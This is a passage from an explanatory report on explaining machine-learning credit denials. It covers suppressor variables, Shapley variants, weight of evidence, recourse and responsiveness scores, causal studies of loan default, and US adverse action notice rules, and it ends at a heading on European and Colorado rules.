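One applicant has a strain of 0.5 and applies in a quiet season, when the swing is −2. The balance is therefore −1.5, which is low for the year but high for the season. Compared with an average applicant, the balance contributes −1.5 to the score and the season contributes +2, so the score is 0.5. If the lender denies anyone who scores above 0.3, this applicant is denied, and the top feature is the season, which is unrelated to default.

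For an applicant with the same strain, the season ranks first whenever the swing is below −0.25, which happens 40 percent of the time if the swing follows a standard normal distribution.

The example adapts one from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024). A feature like the season is a suppressor variable, which carries no information about the outcome by itself but improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. In the paper's medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model needs the patient's age to determine whether a reading is high.

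B can get a larger weight than A even if the noise in the two features doesn't match exactly. If the noise in A and the noise in B have correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the best linear model gives B a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ for every 1 on A. With a correlation of 0.9 and twice as much noise in A as in B, the suppressor B gets a weight of −1.8 for every 1 on the informative feature A.

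Haufe and colleagues say an attribution method has the statistical association property if every feature it marks as important is associated with the outcome. Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all lack this property. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for the importance that common methods assign to suppressors in a two-feature model. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested popular methods on data where the important features were known, and many performed poorly when suppressors were present.

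Faithfulness tests don't detect the problem, because the model does use the season. If the lender reruns the model with an average season and the same balance, the score falls from 0.5 to −1.5 and the applicant passes, so the season is a but-for feature. However, if the applicant had applied in an average season under the same strain, the balance would have been higher, at 0.5. The score would still have been 0.5, and the lender would still have denied the loan.

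The association property is a useful check on claims about default, but it is not enough to identify a cause and should not always be required. Utilization in the table above passes the check without causing any defaults. A real cause can also fail it. Suppose a young credit file raised the risk for people with low utilization and lowered it equally for people with high utilization. File age might then have no overall association with default, even though it affected everybody's risk.

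In the April 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues urge researchers to formally define what an explanation is for before they design a method. Developers would first find out what users need to know and turn that into a precise problem, then build a method and test it on data with known answers. In their view, many methods were developed in the reverse order, so the algorithm itself defines what "important" means. If a denial notice named the season, it would correctly identify what raised the score relative to an average applicant, but not what about this person suggests a default.

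### What a feature adds to the evidence

Sudjianto and Burakov define a measure for the second question. Traditional weight of evidence, which lenders have long used to build scorecards, gives everybody with, say, 85 percent utilization the same value, based on how common such utilization is among defaulters and other borrowers. Conditional weight of evidence depends on the rest of the applicant's record:

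W = (log-odds of default given the whole record) − (log-odds given the record without this feature)

In the earlier example, an applicant's card balances and limits raised the estimated risk from 10 to 20 percent, which multiplied the odds by 2.25. The conditional weight of evidence is therefore log 2.25 = 0.81.

The 0.81 compares the applicant with everyone who has the same remaining record, whereas an attribution for a denial compares the applicant with people who passed. It is also not a share of the score, and the weights don't have to add up to the total evidence in the record. If two features record the same late payment, each has a weight of zero, because the other already reveals it. If two features are informative only in combination, each gets the full weight, so the sum is twice the total. Among the denied applicants in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the whole record supplied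 1.39 to 1.58 units of evidence on average, but the weights of the six factors added up to only 0.74 to 0.88.

The weight also doesn't measure the effect of an intervention. In the table of 1,000 borrowers, learning that someone has high utilization raises the estimated risk from 10 to 17.5 percent, a weight of 0.65, even though utilization has no effect there. The season in the suppressor example would also get a positive weight, because the applicant's low balance suggests little strain until the lender takes the season into account.

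Dividing evidence the way Shapley values divide a score makes proxies look more important. Sudjianto and Burakov averaged each factor's evidence over every order in which a lender could learn the factors. They then removed installment debt from the formula that determined default in their simulation. Its conditional weight fell to exactly zero, as it should, but its order-averaged share for denied applicants fell only from 0.129 to 0.116, because installment debt still indicated financial stress whenever it came early in the order.

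A lender has to estimate both sets of log-odds, for example by training a second model without the feature. Sudjianto and Burakov got smaller errors by training the second model to predict the first one's probabilities instead of the defaults. With this method, the typical error was 0.09 to 0.18, which is small compared with the differences between applicants in late payments or card use but nearly as large as those in installment debt. That result depends on the first model being accurate, as it was in their simulation.

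### Learning only from approved borrowers

Lenders usually observe repayment only for people they approved, which can distort the evidence even if the model's estimate for each complete record is correct. Suppose a group of applicants have identical records except for utilization. Half have low utilization and a default rate of 5 percent, and the other half have high utilization and a default rate of 20 percent. The whole group's default rate is 12.5 percent, so high utilization has a conditional weight of 0.56.

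If the lender instead approved everyone with low utilization but only one in five applicants with high utilization, the default rate among approved borrowers would be 7.5 percent, because the lender would have rejected most of the riskier applicants. The same 20 percent risk would then be further above the average, and the weight of high utilization would double to 1.13.

Sudjianto and Burakov measured this distortion in a simulation in which an earlier policy decided approvals. For people whom the current model would deny, using only approved borrowers inflated the weight of card use by 0.54 on average and that of late payments by 0.74. The weights of file age and installment debt didn't change, because the earlier policy had ignored both. The distortion is therefore largest for the people who receive denial notices, and it affects the features that the lender already used to deny applicants.

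These figures assume that the earlier policy relied only on information in the record. If loan officers had also approved some people with high utilization because they knew of a new job or a wealthy relative, the default rate among approved borrowers would understate the risk of other people with the same record.

A lender can approve some applicants at random to learn how often people with high credit utilization default when nobody screens them out. In a Nigerian trial described in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022), a digital lender automatically approved half of 46,937 new applicants regardless of their credit scores. The maximum first loans were between about $2.75 and $35.75, so each mistaken approval cost the lender little, whereas a mortgage lender would lose much more. Random approval would still not show whether high utilization is the reason these people default.

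### Adding causes to Shapley values

Two variants of the Shapley value account for how features affect each other. One, introduced in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019), averages only over the orders in which known causes enter before their effects. It fills in absent features as the conditional version does. It lacks the symmetry property, which would force two equally informative features to share credit equally even if one caused the other.

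*Causal Shapley Values* keeps every order and changes the value function instead:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

This is the average score if someone set the features in S to the applicant's values and the other features responded. In the suppressor example, the season affects the balance, but the balance doesn't affect the season. Setting the season to −2 lowers the expected balance by 2 as well, so the expected score stays at 0. Setting the balance to −1.5 leaves the season at its average, and the expected score is −1.5. With both set, the score is 0.5. (The conditional row below assumes that strain and the swing are independent and follow standard bell curves.)

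| Version | Balance | Season |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −1.5 | **2.0** |
| Conditional | −0.125 | **0.625** |
| Causal | −0.5 | **1.0** |
| Asymmetric, season first | **0.5** | 0 |

Only the asymmetric version assigns the season a contribution of zero. In the causal version, the balance enters first in half of the orders, and the season then raises the score from −1.5 to 0.5. The season adds nothing in the other half, so its average contribution is 1.0. An irrelevant feature can therefore rank first even when the method uses the correct causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which.

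The asymmetric version can also change a ranking by crediting features for their effects on other features. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value, but it received the largest value when they placed age, sex, race and native country before the other features. This happened because sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model also uses.

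But asymmetric Shapley values require the correct causal ordering. *Causal Shapley Values* gives the example of a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is present. Each feature gets 0.25 when the output is 1. If an analyst puts the first feature before the second, even though neither affects the other, the asymmetric values become 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

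Neither method requires a complete graph. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) requires the user to arrange groups of features in causal order. For causal Shapley values, the user must also specify whether a hidden common cause affects the features within each group. A lender may not know even this much. Suppose a model uses only late payments, and an applicant is two units above average on both late payments and utilization. People with that much utilization average one unit more late payments than others. If utilization leads to late payments, the causal values are 0.5 for utilization and 1.5 for late payments. If a lost job causes both, the values are 0 and 2. The credit records could be the same in either case.

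*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn the graph from the data with the PC algorithm, which looks for features that become independent once others are known. In its standard form, the algorithm assumes that no hidden cause affects two of the features, but in credit records lost jobs, illness and divorce are such causes. Frye and colleagues also note that methods for discovering graphs vary greatly in performance and that datasets often contain hundreds or thousands of features. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026), a study of mortgage denials, instead assumes a graph that includes an unmeasured cause of both the applicants' finances and the lender's decision.

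Even with a perfect graph of the features, these values wouldn't measure effects on default. Both methods divide the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction among the features. In the table of 1,000 borrowers, utilization is the only feature, so every version assigns it the whole difference, even though changing it would prevent no defaults.

### Studies of what makes people default

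Economists have estimated causal effects on default by finding or creating situations in which one possible cause varies separately from the others. In *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, Ganong and Noel (2023) studied negative equity (owing more than the home is worth), a strong predictor of mortgage default. They linked mortgage records to bank accounts for 3.2 million borrowers.

Ganong and Noel's method relies on people who default even though their homes are worth more than their loans. Negative equity can't be the reason for those defaults, so Ganong and Noel assume that a life event such as a lost job must be. They use the fall in these borrowers' incomes before default as a benchmark for defaults caused by life events. If borrowers with negative equity defaulted only because the house was no longer worth paying for, their incomes should have fallen less than this benchmark.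 The two groups' incomes fell almost equally.

Ganong and Noel conclude that negative equity alone caused at most 6 percent of defaults among borrowers who had it. Life events alone caused 70 percent, and the other 24 percent required both. Eliminating negative equity would therefore have prevented 30 percent of these defaults, and eliminating life events would have prevented 94 percent. Negative equity predicts default so well partly because people who have it are also more likely to lose income.

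A real cause can also look unimportant if the data measure it badly. Many earlier studies, including "Negative Equity Trumps Unemployment in Predicting Mortgage Defaults", used regional unemployment rates because they lacked data on which borrowers had lost their jobs. A regional rate is a poor indicator of whether a particular borrower is out of work, so an attribution method would tend to rank it low no matter how much job loss contributes to missed payments.

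Other mortgage studies also find that lost income and other shocks matter a great deal. Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2015), in *Can't Pay or Won't Pay?*, estimated that losing a job raises the likelihood of default as much as a 35 percent fall in home equity. Low (2022) matched a survey of borrowers to administrative data and found that events lenders usually can't observe, including illness, divorce and unexpected expenses, triggered nearly all defaults.

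*Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2018) reports a large experiment with a Mexican bank, which randomly assigned 144,000 cardholders to interest rates between 15 and 45 percent and minimum monthly payments of 5 or 10 percent. Random assignment matters because lenders normally charge riskier people more, so in ordinary loan data a high interest rate predicts default whether or not it causes any. The researchers also matched the cardholders to employment records and used large layoffs to estimate the effect of losing a job on default.

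| Change | Effect on the share of cardholders who defaulted |
|---|---|
| Interest rate of 15% instead of 45% | −2.5 points over 26 months |
| Minimum payment of 10% instead of 5% | +0.8 points over 26 months, −1 point in the years after the experiment |
| Job loss | +7.6 points over 18 months |

Over the same 18 months, losing a job had about seven times the effect of the 30-point difference in interest rates. Mexican central bank regulators had predicted that the lower rate would reduce defaults by 8.6 points. Changing the minimum payment is the closest thing here to an experiment on Ines's card balances. Castellanos and colleagues suggest that higher minimum payments strained people's budgets at first and later reduced defaults by leaving them with less debt. So card debt probably causes some missed payments, but the long-run effect was small compared with the 41 percent of cardholders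 who defaulted in that period.

Account age would rank high in a model of these borrowers. Of those who had been with the bank for less than a year when the experiment began, 36 percent defaulted, compared with 18 percent of those who had been there for at least two years. The newer cardholders were also 1.34 times as likely to lose a formal job. If about half of them did, compared with 37 percent of the others, and losing a job raised the chance of default by 7.6 percentage points, job loss would explain only about one point of the 18-point gap. Even with employment records, most of the reason account age predicts default remains unknown.

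### Whether the denial was a mistake

An applicant might hope to use an attribution to show that the lender was wrong to deny them. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two ways a denial can be wrong. One is that the applicant would have repaid the loan. The other is that the true default rate among people with the same record is below the lender's limit, so the model's estimate for that record was too high.

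SHAP can't reveal either mistake by itself, because it uses the model and a set of records but no data on who repaid. Its values would be the same whether the model was right or wrong about the applicant.

An explanation can still raise suspicion by conflicting with common sense, as LIME might if it showed that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if common sense is right and LIME fits the model closely enough, the conflict shows only that the model's estimate is wrong for some record near the applicant's. Nearly every model is wrong somewhere, and its estimate for this applicant may be correct. Counterfactual explanations can go a little further and show that the model makes a wrong decision somewhere nearby, but the mistake may be approving a similar person rather than denying this applicant.

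They argue that other evidence gives better grounds for reversing a denial. One kind is proof that the lender used incorrect data and would have approved the corrected record. Another is disagreement among models the lender has equally good reason to trust. If 30 of 100 such models would approve an applicant and 70 would not, at least 30 are wrong, whichever decision is correct. A lender could reject that argument if it had a good reason to prefer its own model.

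The strongest evidence concerns facts that aren't among the model's inputs. If Ines's employer had restored her hours, a letter saying so would be direct evidence about whether she will miss another payment, even though no feature in the lender's model would change.

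## Whether changing the top feature would win approval

An applicant who can't show that a denial was a mistake may still want to be approved next time. To that person, "credit utilization too high" looks like an instruction to pay down the cards. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* cites Byrne's argument that people affected by a decision often prefer explanations that show how to get a better outcome. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) says that US lawmakers also wanted denial notices to educate consumers.

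Recourse is a person's ability to reverse a decision through changes they can make. An attribution can't show whether an applicant has recourse, because it uses only the model, the applicant's record and a reference, none of which shows what the applicant can change. Nobody can change their age, and a credit history can get longer but not shorter. Some features change only along with others. For example, each extra year of account history comes with an extra year of age, and a savings balance requires a savings account.

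### The responsiveness score

Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measure what an applicant could achieve by changing one feature. For an applicant with record x, the responsiveness score of feature j is

μⱼ(x) = reachable records that the model approves / all reachable records

A record is reachable if the applicant could get to it by changing feature j and whatever else must change as a result. Each reachable record has the form x + v + z(v), where v is the change in feature j and z(v) is the resulting change in the other features.

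In their example, the applicant is 24 years old and has three loans and no guarantor.

| Feature changed | Reachable records | Decisions | Responsiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | 2 loans, 1 loan, no loans | approve, deny, approve | 2/3 |
| Guarantor | has a guarantor | approve | 1 |
| Age | none | none | 0 |

Any feasible change to a feature with a score of 1 reverses the denial, and no feasible change to a feature with a score of 0 does. If every feature scores 0, the applicant either has to change several features at once or can't reverse the denial at all. Cheon and colleagues call the second case a fixed prediction.

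When features have only a few possible values, a program can list every reachable record. For continuous features, Cheon and colleagues draw 500 feasible changes at random. If at least 1 percent of feasible changes led to approval, the chance that all 500 would fail would be less than 1 percent, so 500 failures are good evidence that changing the feature would almost never win approval.

We can also calculate responsiveness scores for Ines, whose utilization ranked first. If her score changes linearly with utilization, lowering it from 90 to 30 percent would not be enough, but anything below 20 percent would get her approved. That is 20 points of a 90-point range, so utilization has a responsiveness score of 0.22. If the lender's smallest loan is $1,000, she could request between $1,000 and her original $11,000, and the lender would approve amounts up to $4,000. That is $3,000 of a $10,000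 range, so the loan amount scores 0.30, although it contributed least to the gap between her and the reference.

These scores are not Ines's chances of success, because the formula gives equal weight to every reachable record, while a real person is more likely to pay off a little debt than nearly all of it. Ines has no savings, so her true score for utilization is zero. The formula also sets no deadline. In two years her account will be three years old, which would get her approved if nothing else changed, but she needs the loan this month.

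### Denials that no change can reverse

A model can produce fixed predictions even when it uses features that people can change. Cheon and colleagues give an example with two features, whether a person is at least 60 and whether they have at least $60,000 in savings.

| | Savings under $60,000 | Savings of $60,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 10 of 50 repaid: deny | 30 of 40 repaid: approve |
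| 60 or older | 10 of 30 repaid: deny | 10 of 40 repaid: deny |

The most accurate model approves only younger people with savings. If an older applicant with little savings saves more, the model will still deny the loan. But if the lender explains the denial by comparing the applicant with a younger saver, age and savings each get half of the attribution, because being older or having little savings is enough on its own for a denial. A notice listing low savings would accurately describe that comparison, but the applicant could save for years and still be denied.

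### Experiments on three credit datasets

Cheon and colleagues tested how often SHAP and LIME name a responsive feature. They used 5,842 home-equity applications from the FICO data, the 1,000 German loan applications and 120,268 borrowers from the public Give Me Some Credit dataset. They converted most features into yes-or-no thresholds, such as utilization of at least 50 percent, and then trained three types of model on each dataset. For every denial, they took the four highest-scoring features from each method, since US regulators recommend giving no more than four reasons.

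The first three columns of figures divide the denied applicants by what it would take to reverse the decision. The last three show how often none of the four listed features was responsive. All figures are percentages of denied applicants.

| Data and model | One feature is enough | Only several together | Fixed prediction | SHAP list unresponsive | LIME list unresponsive | SHAP list unresponsive, changeable features only |
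|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic regression | 41.0 | 36.8 | 22.2 | 77.3 | 92.7 | 70.3 |
| Home equity, random forest | 31.7 | 37.0 | 31.3 | 78.2 | 86.5 | 76.7 |
| Home equity, boosted trees | 25.3 | 21.6 | 53.1 | 82.3 | 93.2 | 79.6 |
| German, logistic regression | 74.2 | 18.3 | 7.4 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 65.1 |
| German, random forest | 48.0 | 23.4 | 28.6 | 89.1 | 100.0 | 64.6 |
| German, boosted trees | 68.2 | 20.0 | 11.8 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 67.3 |
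| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4 | 12.0 | 15.6 | 46.8 | 65.5 | 33.1 |
| Give Me Some Credit, random forest | 93.2 | 6.6 | 0.2 | 26.8 | 56.5 | 21.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit, boosted trees | 76.0 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 43.3 | 41.8 | 30.6 |

On the home-equity data, SHAP failed to list a responsive feature for 77 percent of denied applicants with logistic regression and 82 percent with boosted trees, but much of this failure was unavoidable. With logistic regression, 59 percent of denied applicants could not have reversed the decision by changing any single feature, so a perfect method could have listed a responsive feature for only 41 percent. SHAP did so for 22.7 percent. With boosted trees, it did so for 17.7 percent, out of a possible 25.3 percent. With both models, SHAP therefore found a responsive feature for more than half of the applicants who had one.

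For home-equity applicants under logistic regression, the first-ranked feature was responsive for at most 22.7 percent with SHAP and 7.3 percent with LIME, because those are the shares whose lists contained any responsive feature. Cheon and colleagues chart responsiveness by rank but don't give exact rates.

Removing unchangeable features from the ranking helped little on the home-equity data, where it reduced SHAP's failures by between 1.5 and 7 percentage points. A changeable feature can still be unresponsive because changing it isn't enough to bring the applicant under the cutoff. The reduction was much larger on the German data, where the failure rate with logistic regression fell from 100 to 65.1 percent.

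But the German results depend heavily on which features the study treats as changeable. It treats only nine of the 36 that way, and the other 27 include eight that describe the amount or length of the loan. A real applicant can usually ask for a smaller or shorter loan. For the German applicant at the beginning of this report, the top-ranked feature was the loan's 48-month length. By the study's standard, that reason would be unresponsive even if the bank would have approved a 24-month loan.

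The home-equity study has a similar problem. It holds an outside credit score fixed, although paying off debt would probably improve it. Cheon and colleagues say the scores they compute are upper bounds, because people may face obstacles the researchers don't know about. But this is true only if the features they hold fixed cannot change.

The study's ranking method may also have worsened the results for SHAP and LIME. The charts rank features by the absolute size of their attributions. If the lists of four features do too, some lists include features that counted in the applicant's favor. Several tools in the FinRegLab study also had worse results because of this mistake.

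### Which way to change it, and by how much

Naming even a responsive feature can be poor advice if the notice doesn't say how to change it. In a further experiment, Cheon and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model on Give Me Some Credit, leaving its continuous features as they were. One applicant was using 99 percent of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66 percent utilization, denied them at 55 percent, and approved them again at anything below about 50 percent. Paying off more debt than necessary could therefore lead to a denial.

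Monthly income appeared in 48.1 percent of SHAP's explanations, and in 20.6 percent of those, changing it could have led to approval. In 10.7 percent of cases, however, only a lower income would have led to approval. One applicant who earned $4,100 a month would have had to earn at least $581 less to be approved.

For 69 percent of the denied applicants, at least one feature was responsive, meaning that changing it alone could win approval, but SHAP's lists included a responsive feature for only 28 percent. The researchers then counted only features that would win approval at any value past some threshold, and only if the change needed was in the direction people would expect. SHAP's lists included such a feature for 6 percent of applicants, and lists built from responsiveness scores included one for 32 percent. Even a method designed for recourse therefore could not give most applicants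 simple advice about one feature.

Some of this strange behavior comes from flaws in the model. It separated good from bad borrowers much better in its training data than in new data (0.937 against 0.830 on the measure used in the FinRegLab study), which suggests that it learned some accidental patterns. If a lender constrained its model so that higher utilization never lowered the estimated risk, the model would not approve someone at 66 percent utilization and deny the same person at 55 percent.

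### When one change moves other features

Unlike a rerun of the model, people's actions rarely change one feature and leave the rest fixed. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone for whom

salary + 5 × balance

reaches 225,000. (Here a higher number is better.) The applicant has 200,000 and so falls 25,000 short. With the other feature fixed, approval would require either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

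Suppose, though, that people in this applicant's position save 30 percent of their salary. The effect of a raise can then be worked out in three steps:

1. Infer what is particular to this person. Thirty percent of $75,000 is $22,500, so $2,500 of the balance came from something else.
2. Set the salary to its new value, say $85,000.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on it. The new balance is 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

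The total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, which is enough. The applicant needs a raise of $10,000, not $25,000.

An attribution's ranking would mislead anyone looking for advice here. When the baseline is an approved applicant with exactly this new salary and balance, the salary accounts for 10,000 of the missing 25,000 and the balance for 15,000. The balance ranks first, even though a raise alone would close the whole gap.

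Advice can also fail because following it changes other features. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that considers income and length of employment. Suppose an applicant who has been in the same job for three years must lower their score by 0.4 points to be approved. Each additional $5,000 of income lowers the score by 0.5, and each year in the job lowers it by 0.2. If only the applicant's income rose by $5,000, the lender would approve them. But if they changed jobs to earn that money, they would lose the 0.6-point benefit of their three years, and their score would end up 0.1 higher than before. Staying another year and getting a raise of only $2,500 would lower the score by 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45, which is enough for approval.

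Karimi and colleagues prove that acting only on the features that a counterfactual explanation changes will in general produce the promised record only if those features affect no others. They propose searching for the cheapest set of actions instead of the smallest change in the record:

minimize cost(A) such that the model approves the record that results from A

where A is a set of actions and the resulting record includes their side effects. This method, known as causal recourse, needs equations for how the features affect each other and assumes that no hidden cause affects several of them. Lenders seldom know that much. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which surveys this work, later research proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, although a method that knows only which features affect which can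 find actions that are likely to succeed.

Counterfactual explanations avoid this difficulty because they make a narrower claim. Wachter and her co-authors pointed out in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that such explanations describe the decision-maker and require no knowledge of causes in the world. The statement "with an income of $35,000, you would have been approved" therefore does not predict what will happen after a raise.

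Responsiveness scores account for side effects through the term z(v), but the experiments covered only side effects that are certain to happen, such as the applicant getting older. *Statistical Inference for Model Responsiveness Audits* extends the scores to uncertain side effects. The auditor specifies how likely each one is and estimates responsiveness by running the model. The estimate can still be wrong if those probabilities are wrong.

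### Other assumptions behind the advice

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions that people make when they treat highlighted features as useful advice. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. This assumption fails in the employment example, because "increase your income" could mean changing jobs, working longer hours or waiting for a raise.

Training data also can't show how hard a change is for a particular applicant, though programs that look for the smallest change often assume it can. Such a program has to compare dollars of income with months of employment, and it often does so by how much each feature varies among applicants. If an applicant could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in their job for another six months, the better choice depends on how soon they need the money and whether a better-paid job is available.

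Advice on how to win approval also tends to leave out effects on the rest of the applicant's life. For example, a parent who works extra shifts might satisfy the lender but pay more for child care than the shifts bring in.

Finally, the advice assumes that the model won't change, that increasing a favorable feature always improves the applicant's chances, and that the only outcomes are approval and denial. If Ines waits two years for her account to age, the lender may have replaced its model by then. It might also approve her at an interest rate she can't afford.

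To give applicants better advice, a lender would have to ask about their savings, family and job prospects, which it otherwise has no reason to know about. Barocas and colleagues find it paradoxical that explanations meant to respect people's autonomy lead the lender to intrude on their privacy and decide what is best for them.

### Accurate reasons that nobody can act on

An unresponsive reason can still be true. Suppose an applicant's score is 2 points above the cutoff, and a past bankruptcy adds 3 points to it. The bankruptcy is the largest contributor and a but-for feature, but its responsiveness score is zero because the applicant can't undo it.

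A feature can be unresponsive because the applicant can't change it, because the feasible changes aren't large enough to reverse the decision, or because it has no effect on the score. Only the last would show that the attribution was wrong about the model. The failure rates in the table combine all three cases, so they measure how useful SHAP and LIME are for recourse, not how faithfully they describe the model. Cheon and colleagues accept that attribution methods can identify the main reasons for a prediction without offering a way to change it.

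Changing a feature that has zero attribution can also win approval. If neither the applicant nor the reference has a guarantor, the lack of one contributes nothing to the gap between their scores, but finding a guarantor might still get the applicant approved.

According to Barocas and colleagues, the reasons that US law requires are more like a justification, telling people what counted against them, while counterfactual explanations are meant to guide their next step. Guidance alone can leave out errors that an applicant could dispute. For example, the experiments treat a history of late payments as unchangeable, so a notice limited to responsive features would omit even a late payment recorded by mistake.

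Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders could withhold explanations from people with fixed predictions and alert developers or regulators instead. On the home-equity data, 53 percent of the applicants denied by the boosted-tree model would then receive no explanation. Withholding explanations would spare them useless advice, but so would giving them the true reasons and adding that no change they could make would currently reverse the decision.

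## Turning the ranking into a denial notice

In the United States, denied applicants get an adverse action notice with a few short reasons, such as "credit utilization too high". Few denied applicants see an attribution. The lender has to decide which reasons to list and how to word them, and the law limits both choices.

### What US law requires

Congress added the duty to explain denials to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. As Shanklin and colleagues note, the duty also covers some unfavorable changes to existing accounts. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. It must then give its specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the bureau's official interpretation of the notice rules, contains the parts that matter most for an attribution:

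- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, even if the problem was too short a residence.
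- The lender may choose among various methods of selecting the reasons.

The reasons must also come from the stage where the application failed. If an applicant passes the credit model but a loan officer rejects the application, the lender has to give the officer's reasons. If a fixed rule denies everyone with a past bankruptcy, the lender has to name the bankruptcy.

The lender must disclose the factor it used, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with creditworthiness. The rules don't require the lender to know what makes people default. In the earlier example of the card balance and the season, if the season was the main reason for the model's denial, the lender would have to name it. The rules also prevent US lenders from following Cheon and colleagues' suggestion that people who cannot reverse a denial might get no explanation.

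The official interpretation doesn't define "principal reason", so it is harder to tell whether the term means a large contributor or a deciding feature. Its two example methods both measure contributions. In the first, the lender calculates the average score on each factor among applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, then names the factors on which the denied applicant fell furthest below those averages. The second method uses the averages for all applicants instead.

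On an additive scorecard, these shortfalls equal the interventional Shapley values with that group as the reference. The scorecard from earlier sections had weights of 0.5 per late payment, 2.0 for utilization and 0.3 per inquiry. The denied applicant had two late payments, 90 percent utilization and three inquiries. Suppose the groups have the averages shown here.

| Comparison group | Group averages | Late payments | Utilization | Inquiries |
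|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants just past the cutoff | 0.6 late payments, 75% utilization, 1.5 inquiries | **0.7** | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| All applicants | 0.4 late payments, 40% utilization, 1 inquiry | 0.8 | **1.0** | 0.6 |

Late payments rank first under one approved method and utilization under the other. With only three factors, the lender could list them all and avoid the problem. The official interpretation has no rule about the order of the reasons, so an applicant who assumes the first one mattered most is relying on the lender to have listed them by importance.

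Both methods also assume that each factor has its own score. That is true of a scorecard, but in a model with interactions, someone must first decide how to divide the joint effects among the factors. The CFPB accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either method, but neither gives a result for joint effects to compare with. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the rules don't settle how joint effects should influence which reasons a lender discloses. A lender can therefore defend a Shapley ranking under Regulation B even if it can't show that the top factor decided the case.

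### What the notices are for

Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they knew they would have to explain their decisions, one purpose of the notices that Shanklin and colleagues trace to the legislative history. The Federal Reserve (1999), then responsible for Regulation B, wrote that the notices let some people identify and remedy credit problems and may help detect unlawful discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues add that the notices help applicants correct errors in their records.

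Each purpose requires something different from the list of reasons. To discourage discrimination, the notice has to reveal what the lender actually used. Otherwise, a lender that rejected someone for a protected characteristic could name a harmless reason instead. To correct errors, applicants need to know about any entry whose correction could have changed the decision. To do better next time, they need to know something they can change.

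For Ines, these were three different features. Utilization contributed most, the missed payment was the entry most worth checking, and the loan amount was the only thing she could change that month. Her model has only four features, so a notice with four reasons would list them all. A lender whose model has several hundred must leave most of them out, so what an applicant learns depends partly on the lender's purpose in choosing the reasons.

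### Examinations, withdrawn guidance and the 2026 rule

In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB issued two circulars on credit denials by algorithm. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the circulars made clear that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made with complex models.

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes examinations of auto lenders whose models in some cases had more than a thousand input variables. The lenders had not validated that their methods for selecting reasons for denial produced accurate results. Examiners told them to test and validate those methods, and the lenders responded with new procedures and reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing. The report doesn't show how common the problem was, because the CFPB protects lenders' anonymity by using the plural even when a finding may concern only one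 of them.

The published findings don't specify what counts as validation. As the tests of faithfulness showed, a ranking can do well on one test and poorly on another when features interact. A lender could report a good result on either test and still not know whether changing the feature behind its first stated reason would have changed the decision.

Four months later, the bureau withdrew many of the guidance documents it had issued since 2011 (CFPB, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal*, 2025). The two circulars were among them, according to Shanklin and colleagues. In its summary of the notice (2025), the National Consumer Law Center counts 67 withdrawn documents and points out that the bureau did not dispute their content. The bureau withdrew them mainly because it had adopted a policy of not issuing guidance, and it planned to review whether to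 reinstate some.

In April 2026 the bureau also amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, lists the three areas that changed: disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programs. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the amendments kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, the kind of discrimination that notices mainly deter.

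The duty to give accurate reasons therefore rests on the statute, the regulation and the official interpretation, none of which exempts complicated models. In 2025 the bureau withdrew its explicit statement that anyone who uses an attribution method must be able to validate it. Lenders still need to validate their methods in practice, because a lender that has never tested its reasons cannot know whether they are accurate.

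### Rules in Europe and Colorado

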